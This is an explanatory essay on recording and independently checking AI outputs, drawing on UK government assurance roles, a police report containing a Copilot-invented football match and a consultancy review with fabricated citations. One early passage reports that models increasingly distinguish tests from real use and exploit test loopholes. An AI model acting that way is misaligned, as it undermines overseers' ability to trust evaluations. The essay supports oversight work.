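# Documenting and independently validating what AI systems produce in real use

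## What does it mean to document and validate an AI output?

Documenting an AI output means recording how it was produced in enough detail that someone who was not there can reconstruct the process later. Validating means testing whether outputs of that kind are fit for the purpose and setting in which people use them. Both are needed wherever an organisation acts on what software produces, such as when a police force follows up a face match, a bank declines a loan, or a hospital files a machine-written note. British government analysts were already doing both when their main tools were spreadsheets, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI.

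An output is anything an AI system produces that someone may act on. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists government examples in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). They include flags on invoices that may be fraudulent, medical images read to assist a diagnosis, details copied from application forms into case files, meeting summaries and translations of obsolete computer code. An output can also be a completed action. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the tasks the model can take over. When the model updates a customer's record, the record has already changed by the time anyone checks it.

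Some outputs reach people who never asked for AI. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace include it by default, and the National Audit Office points out that other mainstream products run it in the background, where users don't always notice it. So an organisation may be acting on AI outputs it has never counted.

A model that passes its developer's pre-release tests may still do poorly in real use, because the testers chose the questions and set the conditions. Each office has its own half-finished spreadsheets, abbreviations and reasons for asking. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give two further reasons why test scores differ from performance on real work: benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often stick to work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the benchmark. The three, who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks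 AI progress, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including newer versions of those two. None met the employee standard, although two of the six top Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Epoch is one small research group, so a hospital or a bank would have to test models on its own work rather than rely on Epoch's percentages.

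Pre-release testing has its own troubles, too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, which makes good test behaviour weaker evidence than it used to be. And the errors that survive are getting harder to spot. Reporting on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks, The Decoder, in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, described weaker models that missed files or returned unusable results, and stronger ones that met the obvious requirements but overlooked details scattered across several sources. (Newer models have since overtaken the ones in that test.)

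Even a high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular output is correct. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and an office uses it 500 times a week, the office should expect about ten wrong outputs a week, and no test score can identify which ten.

### Four questions and four roles

Suppose a manager in a council's housing department is wondering whether to hire another plumber. The manager asks a colleague how long tenants wait for repairs. The colleague gives the repairs database to an AI assistant, which returns an average wait of nine days. Six months later a councillor wants to know where the nine days came from. To find out, the councillor needs a record with answers to four questions:

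- Who framed the question? That covers who wanted the figure, in what words, and for what decision.
- By what method did they answer it? The record should identify the data, the rule for counting a "wait" and the choice of this system for the job.
- What did the system do? It may have skipped every row with an unfamiliar date format, and the colleague's instructions alone would never reveal that.
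- Who checked the result, against what, and who accepted it?

British officials have had a scheme for dividing up these responsibilities for about a decade. It originated in the collapse of the competition for the West Coast Main Line rail franchise in 2012. The National Audit Office records in *Financial modelling in government* (2022) that errors in models contributed to the incorrect information bidders received. The government asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson of the Treasury to examine how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations, including that each model should have a single senior owner throughout its life. The review led to the AQuA Book (for "analytical quality assurance"). The fifteen contributors to its second edition added sections on "black box" models, as the Government Actuary's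 Department recounts in *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). These models, which include most AI, have inner workings that people cannot see or easily explain.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) defines four roles. The *commissioner* requests the analysis, sets out what it must achieve and accepts the result as fit for purpose. The *analyst* designs the approach, agrees it with the commissioner and carries it out. The *assurer*, who must be someone other than the analyst, reviews the analyst's own checks, adds more where they seem necessary and reports errors back. The *approver* scrutinises the work of the analyst and assurer and confirms that the analysis has had appropriate assurance. According to a *Frequently Asked Questions* page for people who keep the book's logs, the approver usually leads the analyst's team.

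Set against the four questions, the roles line up like this:

| Question | Role that answers it | In the housing department |
|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question? | Commissioner | The manager |
| By what method? | Analyst | The colleague |
| What did the system do? | No role of its own; the analyst is accountable | The AI assistant did the work |
| Who checked the result? | Assurer, then approver | A second colleague, then the team leader |

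The row about the system is the odd one out because AI separates choosing a method from carrying it out. An analyst who built a spreadsheet in effect did both, and could explain what the spreadsheet did. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub*, a guidance site for analysts, describes AI that already summarises complex evidence, helps with coding and modelling, and supports quality assurance, which together make up much of an analyst's work and a little of an assurer's.

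However, doing the work is different from holding the role. A team or committee may fill any of the four roles, but the Government Analysis Function requires a single individual to carry overall accountability for each. It does not exclude AI systems by name, but their exclusion is a fairly safe inference because an AI system cannot appear before a parliamentary committee or lose its job. The colleague who put the question to the assistant remains the analyst, and is as accountable for the answer of nine days as if it had come from a calculator.

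Real work is less tidy than the table suggests. Paul Glover of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose paper *Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book* (2014) is the basis for the book's treatment of checking, warns against assuming that a commissioner can specify the work perfectly from outside. The commissioner leads on framing the question but should stay open to evidence that a different one would serve better. Glover had the assurer lead on the choice of approach, but in the book's 2025 edition the analyst designs it and the assurer reviews the plan. With AI, a person may type a loosely worded request and the system may settle on an approach that nobody chose. The only evidence of the method is then evidence of what the system did.

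Even when somebody has checked the final figure, there is reason to document and validate the work behind it. Glover reports that when experienced civil service analysts pooled their views on where analysis goes wrong, they attributed about 80% of errors to the process of the work and 20% to its content. This is a collective impression and nobody counted the errors, so the exact split deserves little weight. But if it is roughly right, a person who reads only the finished page doesn't see where most errors arise.

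### Verification and validation

People often use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, but the difference matters a great deal for AI. *Verification* is testing whether work meets its specification, while *validation* is testing whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it, in the setting where they will use it. Jackson's *Verification, validation and testing*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, puts this in software engineering terms, describing verification as checking whether we are building the software right and validation as checking whether we are building the right software.

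In the plumber example, the colleague gave the assistant a precise instruction to calculate the average number of days from report to completion for repairs completed last quarter. A second colleague redid the calculation by hand for all 80 repairs and also got nine days, so the output passed verification.

The database also holds 40 unfinished repairs, and those tenants have waited an average of 60 days so far. The average across all 120 repairs is (80 × 9 + 40 × 60) ÷ 120, or 26 days, and it rises every day the 40 jobs stay open. The manager wanted to know whether the department needs another plumber. The output fails validation because the nine-day average excludes the tenants whose waits would support hiring one. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed the problem, because the arithmetic was correct. A more capable assistant might or might not have mentioned the open jobs, since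 the specification didn't require it to.

The sources differ in emphasis on how to decide what "fit for purpose" means. Glover treats validation as fundamentally a shared judgement by competent people with evidence in front of them. The Government Analysis Function also relies on judgement but lists things to measure, including accuracy, sensitivity (the share of real cases that a system catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone). Validation seems to need both judgement and measurement. A benefits office that knows its fraud detector catches 95% of fraudulent claims must still decide whether 95% is enough, and how many honest claimants it can justify investigating to reach that rate. If experts agree that a system seems fine but haven't measured anything, their agreement is weak evidence that it works.

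### Checking an output, validating a system, auditing an organisation

In an *output check*, someone examines one output before it is used, as the second colleague in the housing department did with the nine-day figure. Validating a system involves examining many outputs. The council might take 200 of the assistant's past answers, work out the correct answers by a reliable method, and see how often and in what way the assistant goes wrong. In an *audit*, someone examines whether the organisation followed its own procedures: whether the checks took place, whether the named checkers did them, and whether the validation happened when it should have.

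Terminology varies. HM Treasury distinguished peer review from "model audit", a formal critical evaluation of the model itself, which is closer to validation. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies describes a British toolkit of techniques that includes compliance audits, risk assessments, bias audits and formal verification. The guidance behind that toolkit recommends combining several of them.

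Checking single outputs, validating the system and auditing the records need to be combined because each can go well while the others go badly. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong will pass any single check nine times out of ten, and it will produce ten correct answers in a row about one time in three (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so a user learns little about the system from a few good experiences. Validation can establish that an assistant answers questions about repairs correctly 98% of the time, but not whether today's answer is among the other 2%. An auditor may find every form complete and signed in a department where the signatories read nothing before they signed. The audit would be accurate, but the system could still have any error rate.

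Validation goes out of date as well. The Government Analysis Function describes data drift, in which a model trained on historical data performs worse as conditions change, even though nobody has altered the model. If the council changed how it categorises repairs in April, a validation from February would describe how the system performed on data categorised the old way.

### Who holds the evidence

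The *provider* builds or sells the AI system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work. An organisation that builds a system for its own staff is both. In the housing example, the provider is the company behind the assistant and the deployer is the council. Each holds evidence that the other lacks.

The provider knows how it built and trained the system, what the pre-release tests found, what each update changed and which faults other customers have reported. The council knows why the manager wanted the figure, and it has the repairs database, the names of the people who checked, the decision about the plumber and, a year on, what happened to waiting times. Either side may hold the entries that software writes automatically as it runs, depending on the product and the contract. Some deployers also adapt what they buy, for example by having a ready-made model look up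 passages in their own documents before it answers. Nobody can then explain an answer without those documents, which the deployer holds.

So neither side can do the whole job alone. The provider will never learn that the nine-day average left out 40 tenants, and unless the provider discloses it, the council can't tell whether last week's update changed how the assistant reads dates. Bengio and colleagues describe a longer chain of data suppliers, cloud companies, model developers and hosting platforms, and report that limited information sharing along it makes it difficult to determine which risks are most likely or most serious.

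In British government, at least, responsibility stays with the public body rather than spreading along the chain. A department that commissions outside analysis remains accountable for its quality even where, under the Government Analysis Function's rules, the contractor acts as analyst, assurer and approver. The National Audit Office likewise says that each public body using AI tools remains responsible for its own decisions on security, data protection and assurance. This includes departments that use Copilot, the main tool with central government approval. The National Audit Office also describes an asymmetry between the government's digital leaders and the technology providers they deal with, which are often large American companies. It suggests that audit committees ask their organisations whether accountability is clear when AI is embedded in someone else's product.

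## What goes wrong when nobody can say who asked, how, and who checked?

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. Its report mentioned an earlier match in Britain that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, attributed the mistake first to social media and then to Google. Eleven weeks after the force submitted the report, he told MPs that the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot.

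The events can be reconstructed fairly fully from two official accounts. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) sets out the chief inspector of constabulary's preliminary findings for the Home Secretary, after his team collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds detail, partly from confidential evidence. The two accounts agree on most points, though the committee found that AI had played a larger role.

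### The events in order

The force originally planned for away fans to attend. It already knew the match was risky, because in early September it had received intelligence that some local people intended to "arm themselves" against the visitors. But its understanding of the serious disorder around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 tipped it towards a ban.

On 1 October 2025 a West Midlands officer discussed Amsterdam with Dutch police commanders on a video call that nobody recorded. The officer told inspectors that he took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. Cooke's team read the email but could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said, because the documents and the participants' memories differ. Sources also differ on the date. When Guildford and two colleagues appeared before the Home Affairs Committee in January,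 an MP pointed out that a later review had put the call on 2 October.

The loss of those notes matters because accounts differ on how many Dutch police were on duty in Amsterdam. According to the force's records, the Dutch said they had deployed about 2,000 officers. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that on the call they had also mentioned 5,000 officers at an Israeli national team match in Paris. West Midlands Police later used 2,000 in one document and 5,000 in another.

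After the call, and after reading several official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind about admitting away fans. On 7 October the silver commander, the officer responsible for tactics, briefed Birmingham's safety advisory group, a forum in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing. Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans. The gold commander, who was responsible for strategy, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccuracies, including claims that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee later found that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

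On 16 October officers gave the group a second oral briefing, and the group advised cutting the visitors' ticket allocation to zero. The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision. Amid the outcry the force asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, for a peer review, which the unit delivered on 21 October. Elliott, in *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa*, quotes its conclusion that no option was preferable, and that the "least worst" was to admit a reduced number of fans or, subject to talks with the government, to keep the ban. This conclusion is much more equivocal than the headline. The reviewers finished before the force submitted its written report, so they could not have caught the invented match in it.

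The group's chair had asked for that report so that the group could consider the matter afresh on 24 October. The chair wanted information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Cooke found eight inaccuracies in what the force supplied, and they do not all seem to have arisen in the same way. Five of them are set out here:

| What the force wrote | What inspectors found | Origin, as far as is publicly known |
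|---|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The police response in Amsterdam involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put it at 1,200 | A "professional assumption", Guildford told MPs |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The force was wrong to state this as fact | Several sources run together |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Unknown |
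| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver | Unknown |

The official Dutch reports had the canal incident the right way round, and the force had read them.

The match went ahead on 6 November without away fans. Later that month *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. When MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match on 1 December, he put it down to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he explained that an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and "basically Googled". Six days later he corrected this in a letter to the committee, saying that the West Ham match had come from Copilot, that he had only recently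 learned of it, and that he had honestly believed his earlier answers. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but found that people within the force knew about the AI use by 6 January and should have told him.

### What the AI error did and did not cause

The West Ham match first appeared in the report for 24 October, eight days after the group had decided to ban the football fans. The dates therefore don't support Computing's headline, which placed the AI error "behind" the decision. Cooke's team also reviewed the recording of the 16 October meeting and found that the officers who spoke there did not repeat the inaccuracies in the earlier letter.

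False claims from an AI tool may still have had some influence on the ban, because the force sent the letter of 10 October before the decision and, according to the MPs' evidence, drew part of it from an AI search. Cooke did not attribute the letter's errors to AI, but he pointed out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. Nobody has published which of the letter's claims came from the search, so it's hard to judge how much the search influenced the ban.

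The influence was probably modest. By 9 October, when the chair asked for a clearer rationale, the force already preferred to exclude the fans, and the letter was its attempt to justify that preference. Cooke's main finding fits this order of events. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it put them. The AI search seems to have supplied material for a view that officers had already reached. (The date of the Copilot query isn't public either, so an earlier influence can't be ruled out.)

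The written report could still have affected whether the ban was upheld at its second hearing. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, says the report "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. That can't be true of the original decision on 16 October, but it may be true of the group's later failure to reverse it.

### The four questions put to the case

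The safety advisory group's chair asked for the evidence as a rationale for a position the force had already taken, and a request like that encourages people to look for evidence that supports the position. The force narrowed the inquiry further by speaking only to Dutch police, although Maccabi Tel Aviv had played more recently in other European countries. No public document gives the words that the member of staff typed into Copilot. A prompt such as "Where in Britain have this club's fans caused trouble?" would assume that there was trouble to find, unlike "Has this club played in Britain before?"

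According to evidence the Home Affairs Committee saw, the person searched with Copilot without authority and did not at first tell the chief constable. As a result, the chief constable gave MPs two wrong accounts. One line in the file naming Copilot would have prevented both. The committee did not excuse him for not knowing, because MPs had asked him directly about AI on 1 December and he had five weeks to find out.

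What Copilot did is the least clear part of the story. The member of the force who told inspectors about it called the West Ham match "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a fluent falsehood that a model makes up. That is plausible, but Copilot might instead have repeated an error from a web page, or a person might have garbled a correct answer. Each would call for a different remedy, and telling them apart requires the query, the reply and any pages Copilot consulted. The force's report contained none of these. A member of the safety advisory group who read it had no reason to treat the sentence about West Ham differently from one based on police intelligence.

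The silver commander prepared the report and the most senior level of the force approved it. But some of its material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the intelligence bronze commander, the officer in charge of intelligence for the match, took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. In the AQuA Book's terms, the report had an analyst and an approver but no assurer. Without an assurer, an approver can confirm that a document reads well and matches what everyone expects, but a false claim that supports the prevailing view will pass both checks.

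Scrutiny from outside the force was little better. MPs criticised the safety advisory group for not challenging the police, but accepted that such groups aren't equipped to. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job is to hold the force to account, told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence.

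Much of this would have gone wrong without AI. No AI tool was involved in throwing away the notes of the Dutch call, and Cooke found that officers had written up other important records long after the events. In *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, Joyce (2026), the force's head of internal audit, identified poor record keeping as a common root cause of the weaknesses her team had found across the organisation. She gave nine of 27 completed audits one of the two lowest ratings, but concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that the force's controls were generally working. Her team had done no audit work on the Maccabi Tel Aviv match, although she considered the two official accounts.

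### What has happened since

Guildford retired in January 2026, and The Independent's *Acting police chief seeks to repair damage caused by Maccabi Tel Aviv* reported later that month that the force had suspended its use of Copilot. The inspectorate, by then under Michelle Skeer, published its final report in September. According to Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events*, the report has 129 pages and 37 recommendations, mostly about crowds and the law on public events.

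Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that a few of the inspectors' recommendations concern AI. The inspectors want the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover AI in its guidance on managing intelligence. They want chief constables to put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI's help. New guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should tell members to declare where they have used AI and to always have a person verify what it generates. If these rules had been in force and people had followed them, someone would probably have looked up the West Ham match. But a declaration alone would not have shown what Copilot did unless the person who used it had also kept the query and the reply.

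The conduct investigation is still open. When the IOPC launched it, its director general said it would establish who was involved in preparing the report, how they obtained the information and what checks were in place, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. In effect, investigators are reconstructing the record that the force didn't keep, and by August 2026 they had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. That month the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff may have committed gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal, and two other senior officers face the lesser allegation of misconduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has made no findings against any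 of them, and it stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Similar errors got into a report meant to provide assurance. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague and on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and neither did several other works in the references. The review also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

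In October the department replaced the review with a corrected version, in which Deloitte first disclosed that its team had used a generative AI model, through a service the department had licensed. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The Associated Press asked the firm whether AI had generated the errors, but it did not answer that question. The usual account, that a model invented the references, is very likely true, but Deloitte has not confirmed it.

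Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the review's substance, findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the recommendations stood. This could well be true, since a consultant can examine a computer system competently and then attach bad references to the write-up. But Rudge told the Guardian that in several places the corrected version replaced an invented source with several new ones, rather than with the real one the writer had meant to cite. This suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular evidence. Even so, he was reluctant to dismiss the whole review, because its conclusions agreed with what others had found.

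The conclusions may be right, but a reader can't tell that from the review. References let a reader retrace the reasoning, but if the authors found them after writing the conclusions, they show only that support exists. To settle whether the findings were unaffected, Deloitte would have to show which passages the model drafted, what the team was working from at the time, and who checked the footnotes against the originals.

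Comparing this case with Birmingham rules out several of the obvious explanations. Deloitte's team used a tool that its client had licensed, while the police employee used one without authority. No one has accused Deloitte of starting from a fixed view of the answer. In both cases, readers did not know AI had been involved, the false statements were easy to check, and no one who approved the documents seems to have checked them.

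### How common are such failures?

These two cases show that invented facts can get past senior people in large organisations, in documents that those people knew would matter, but two cases are not enough to calculate a rate. That would require knowing how many reports police forces and consultants produce with AI's help, which nobody has counted, and what share of the failures come to light. Two known cases suggest about 20 failures in all if outsiders notice one in ten, and about 2,000 if they notice one in a thousand.

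Both cases came to light under unusual conditions. The Birmingham report leaked to the press during an international row, and journalists then asked the Dutch police about its claims. The Australian review was a public document that happened to cite a colleague of one of its readers. Most of what organisations write with AI gets no such scrutiny. Many invented citations have been found in lawyers' court filings, where an opponent has every reason to look up each one. Few people are in a position to check an internal briefing in the same way, or the incident reports that some American police officers now draft with AI.

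Official counts help only slightly. In October 2026 the IOPC said it was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and knew of other cases that forces had dealt with themselves. It also warned that some forces' professional standards departments may not be sure which cases to refer. A rise in its figures could therefore mean more misuse, or just more referrals. Its director general added that officers may break the rules without realising it, because they don't know what their force allows, and people who don't know they have done anything wrong won't report it.

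The known cases probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to check. One person with a search engine can find out in minutes whether a football match took place or a book exists. But most of the eight inaccuracies in the Birmingham report exaggerated or distorted real events, such as one injured police officer becoming several. Inspectors had to interview the Dutch commanders and compare their accounts with official reports to establish those inaccuracies. If an AI system overstated a real event in a document that nobody leaked, probably nobody would find out.

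## What should the record of one output contain?

Software can automatically keep the exact words of a prompt and the reply, but people have to write down why somebody wanted the answer, what they hoped it would be, and whether the person who approved it had read it. They should do so at the time, because memories differ later, as they did over the police force's call with the Dutch commanders.

How much the record should contain depends on who will read it. *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the firms that audit public companies in the United States, has given auditors a definite answer since 2004. It covers financial audits rather than AI, but the problem is similar, because auditors draw a conclusion from a lot of evidence and other people rely on it without redoing the work. The audit file alone must therefore be enough for "an experienced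 auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to find out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

An audit file is written for a reader who knows auditing and has studied the company's industry, so it needn't explain accounting. For a council's AI output, the equivalent reader would be a competent officer from another council, who knows what a traffic count is but has never heard of the road.

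If the file doesn't show that the work took place, the auditor must prove it with other evidence, and an oral explanation alone isn't enough. The PCAOB considered going further and presuming that undocumented work never happened, as a provision of California law does. It dropped that wording after commenters worried about the effect on court cases.

### The question

The record should first include the wording of the commissioner's request and of the prompt somebody typed into the system, which are often different. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, gives examples of prompts that cause errors by themselves. If an auditor asks for a summary of a complex document without other instructions, the tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, though some parts matter far more to the audit. If an auditor asks a tool to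 assess a company's financial controls one at a time and add up the results, the tool never looks for weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. In both cases the output can look fine to a checker who hasn't seen the prompt.

The record should also name the person who asked and the decision that depends on the answer. In British government, a *specification document* records this. The analyst writes it and the commissioner signs it before the analysis begins. The Government Analysis Function says it should set out the question, its context and limits, the deadline and resources, the acceptable level of risk and the amount of checking required. It may also state how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate, which can save a lot of work. For example, if a committee would keep a road closed whether traffic had fallen by 20% or by 60%, the analyst doesn't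 need a more precise estimate.

The record should also include the answer that people expected or wanted. Neither the AQuA Book nor the main research formats have a field for this, but the Birmingham case is a good argument for one. The force had settled on its position before it looked for a rationale, and a checker who knew that would have known which errors the authors were least likely to notice. People may be reluctant to write "we were hoping for a yes", but it is easier to record facts, such as that the head of department recommended the scheme in March. AS 1215 addresses the same bias by requiring auditors to keep any information they have identified on a significant matter that contradicts their final conclusion, including what they did about it.

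### The method

FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that an audit team using an AI tool to gather evidence or assess risk might record what the tool does, the purpose of using it, its version, the data or prompts the team entered, and why the team considered it appropriate. It is easy to write something bland for the last item. Often the true reason is that time was short, which is a good reason and useful to know because it suggests that nobody had read all the original documents.

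The list of sources should include what the user left out as well as what the system received. It should also give each source's date, because an outdated document can distort the output as badly as a missing one. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool prioritizes the wrong things because some of the memo is no longer true.

The record should also cover alternative methods. The AQuA Book requires user documentation for every analysis, even if the analyst is the only user, and that documentation should cover which methods the analyst considered. A reader who learns that the analyst rejected a slower method can ask whether it would have given a different answer.

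The rest of the record goes in two running lists. In a *decisions log*, the team records each decision, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. In an *assumptions log*, the team records the same details for each assumption and estimates how reliable the assumption is and how much it affects the result. Estimating the effect may be the most valuable part. In the housing department's case, the team would have discovered the problem by working out the effect for an entry like this: "A wait ends when the repair is finished, so open jobs don't count. Effect: lowers the average from 26 days to nine."

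An AI system may make assumptions that nobody notices and therefore nobody logs. A user can ask the system to list its assumptions, which probably helps, but the list is another output that someone has to check.

### The check

"Reviewed" could mean a glance or a week's work, so the record should state what the checker compared the output with. The FRC groups the faults of language models into five kinds: fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Looking up each cited page will expose fabricated or distorted claims but not omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to look up. The checker can find omissions only by reading the source. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor still has to read the minutes.

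If the checker looked at only some of the claims, the record should identify them. AS 1215 gives the example of an auditor who tests every 40th invoice starting from number 452. Anyone can pull the same invoices and repeat the test. Initials beside a list of steps are weaker evidence, and the PCAOB thinks they should generally not be the only proof that someone carried out a procedure.

The record should also include how long the check took. A very short time can show that the check was inadequate, since nobody can compare a 60-page report with its sources in four minutes, though a long check may still be careless. The checker should list what they changed or rejected, because those entries give later users some idea of how the system goes wrong.

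Finally, a named person accepts the output. The AQuA Book pairs this sign-off with an *assurance statement*, a brief description of the checks carried out, the known limitations and any conditions on using the analysis. If the team ran out of time for some checks, they should say so in the statement rather than claim a full check. The approver can then decide whether a partial one is good enough.

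The record also needs a deadline after which nothing can be deleted and any additions are labeled. Otherwise, people can make the record look better after a complaint arrives. Under the current version of AS 1215, auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report (the original limit was 45). After that, they may not delete anything for seven years, and any addition must include the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for it.

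### Disclosure formats from research

Researchers have designed several short forms for declaring AI use, mostly for journal articles. *AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a card with six blocks, running from project details to ethics. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* (Weaver) offers a statement with up to 14 headings for the end of a paper. Weaver is also helping to draft a worldwide standard. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) put the group's proposals out for a second round of consultation from July to October. A third round will seek comments on a draft, according to the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026). The one-page *LLM Usage Documentation Form* is instead meant for ordinary office work.

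| Format | The question | The method | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Usage Card (2023) | Whether AI generated or improved ideas and research questions | Model, version, date and tasks; the questionnaire also invites users to explain why they needed AI | A "yes" that the authors verified the content |
| AID statement | Whether AI helped to frame or revise the research questions | Tools, versions, dates and tasks | No heading |
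| Proposed global standard (2026) | Idea generation and hypothesis development, among 18 kinds of task | The other tasks on the same list | Undecided |
| *LLM Usage Documentation Form* | Purpose, and every prompt | Tool, model and input files | The user's own evaluation; no second person |

The AID statement has a "Conceptualization" heading for the research question. This is a good idea that other organisations could copy, because an AI system can change the answer by rewording the question, even if it makes no errors. In Weaver's sample entry, ChatGPT revised the research questions. The entry would be more useful if it included the wording before and after. In the same sample, Microsoft Copilot verified the themes that the researchers had found in survey responses, but the sample doesn't show whether anyone checked Copilot's work.

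The formats are weakest at recording how the output was checked, though they are improving. The University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* describes the current card, which also covers how the authors reviewed the output. It criticises the sentence "We used AI for writing assistance" for not specifying the tool, the task or how the output was checked.

Weaver and colleagues show how much statements about checking can vary. In their generic sample, the authors review and edit all AI-generated content. In a second, which they label rigorous, at least two authors review everything and verify it against primary sources. This describes much more checking, but it doesn't identify the authors or the sources, so an outsider can't test it much better than the generic one. In a third, Author A re-runs every analysis with established scripts, which an outsider could ask A for, and compares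 the results with the raw data, while Author B checks the interpretations against earlier studies.

### A worked record

Suppose the council in the housing example has closed Mill Lane to through traffic for a one-year trial, and a committee must decide whether to make the closure permanent. Joan Pickering, a transport planner, has one day to summarise eleven documents. She gives them to an AI assistant, which produces two pages containing 24 factual claims. The table compares a weak record of this output with a strong one.

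| Field | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what decision | – | Martin Doyle, head of transport, for the committee's vote on 14 October |
| Wording of the request | – | "Does the evidence support keeping the closure?" |
| Wording of the prompt | – | "Summarise what these documents show about traffic, collisions, bus times and emergency access on Mill Lane and nearby roads. Give a page for every claim. List evidence against the closure separately." |
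| Answer expected | – | Doyle proposed the trial and has publicly backed making it permanent |
| Why AI | – | One day available; a summary by hand would take about two |
| System | "AI used" | The council's licensed assistant, with version and date; full conversation saved in the project folder |
| Sources | – | Eleven documents, listed with dates. Left out: a residents' traffic count, because nobody could establish how they had counted |
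| Alternatives | – | Summarising only the monitoring report by hand; rejected because it doesn't cover emergency access |
| Check | "Output reviewed" | Rashid Hussain, road safety analyst, 6 October. Compared all 24 claims with the cited pages (95 minutes). Read the monitoring report and the fire service's letter in full (50 minutes). Did not read the other nine documents in full |
| Changes | – | Corrected claim 4, deleted claim 11, added one point |
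| Sign-off | – | Linda Beck, planning manager, 7 October, for this committee report only |

The file includes a one-line explanation of each of Hussain's three changes. Claim 4 was that traffic in the area had fallen by 69%. In the monitoring report, traffic on Mill Lane fell by 69%, from 6,200 vehicles a day to 1,900, but traffic on the parallel Station Road rose from 8,000 to 9,400, so the total for the two roads fell by only 20%, from 14,200 to 11,300.

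In claim 11, the assistant credited the closure with cutting collisions from five a year to two. Hussain deleted the claim because the numbers are too small to support it. If collisions occur independently, a road that averages five a year will have two or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. The point he added was the fire service's request for removable bollards, which it made because the detour delays its engines. The assistant had left this out, and Hussain found it only because he read the fire service's letter.

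An outsider can learn from the weak record that AI was involved, which readers of the Birmingham report or the first Deloitte review could not. But the record contains nothing the outsider can test. If the outsider asked Pickering whether she reviewed the output, she would be answering from memory.

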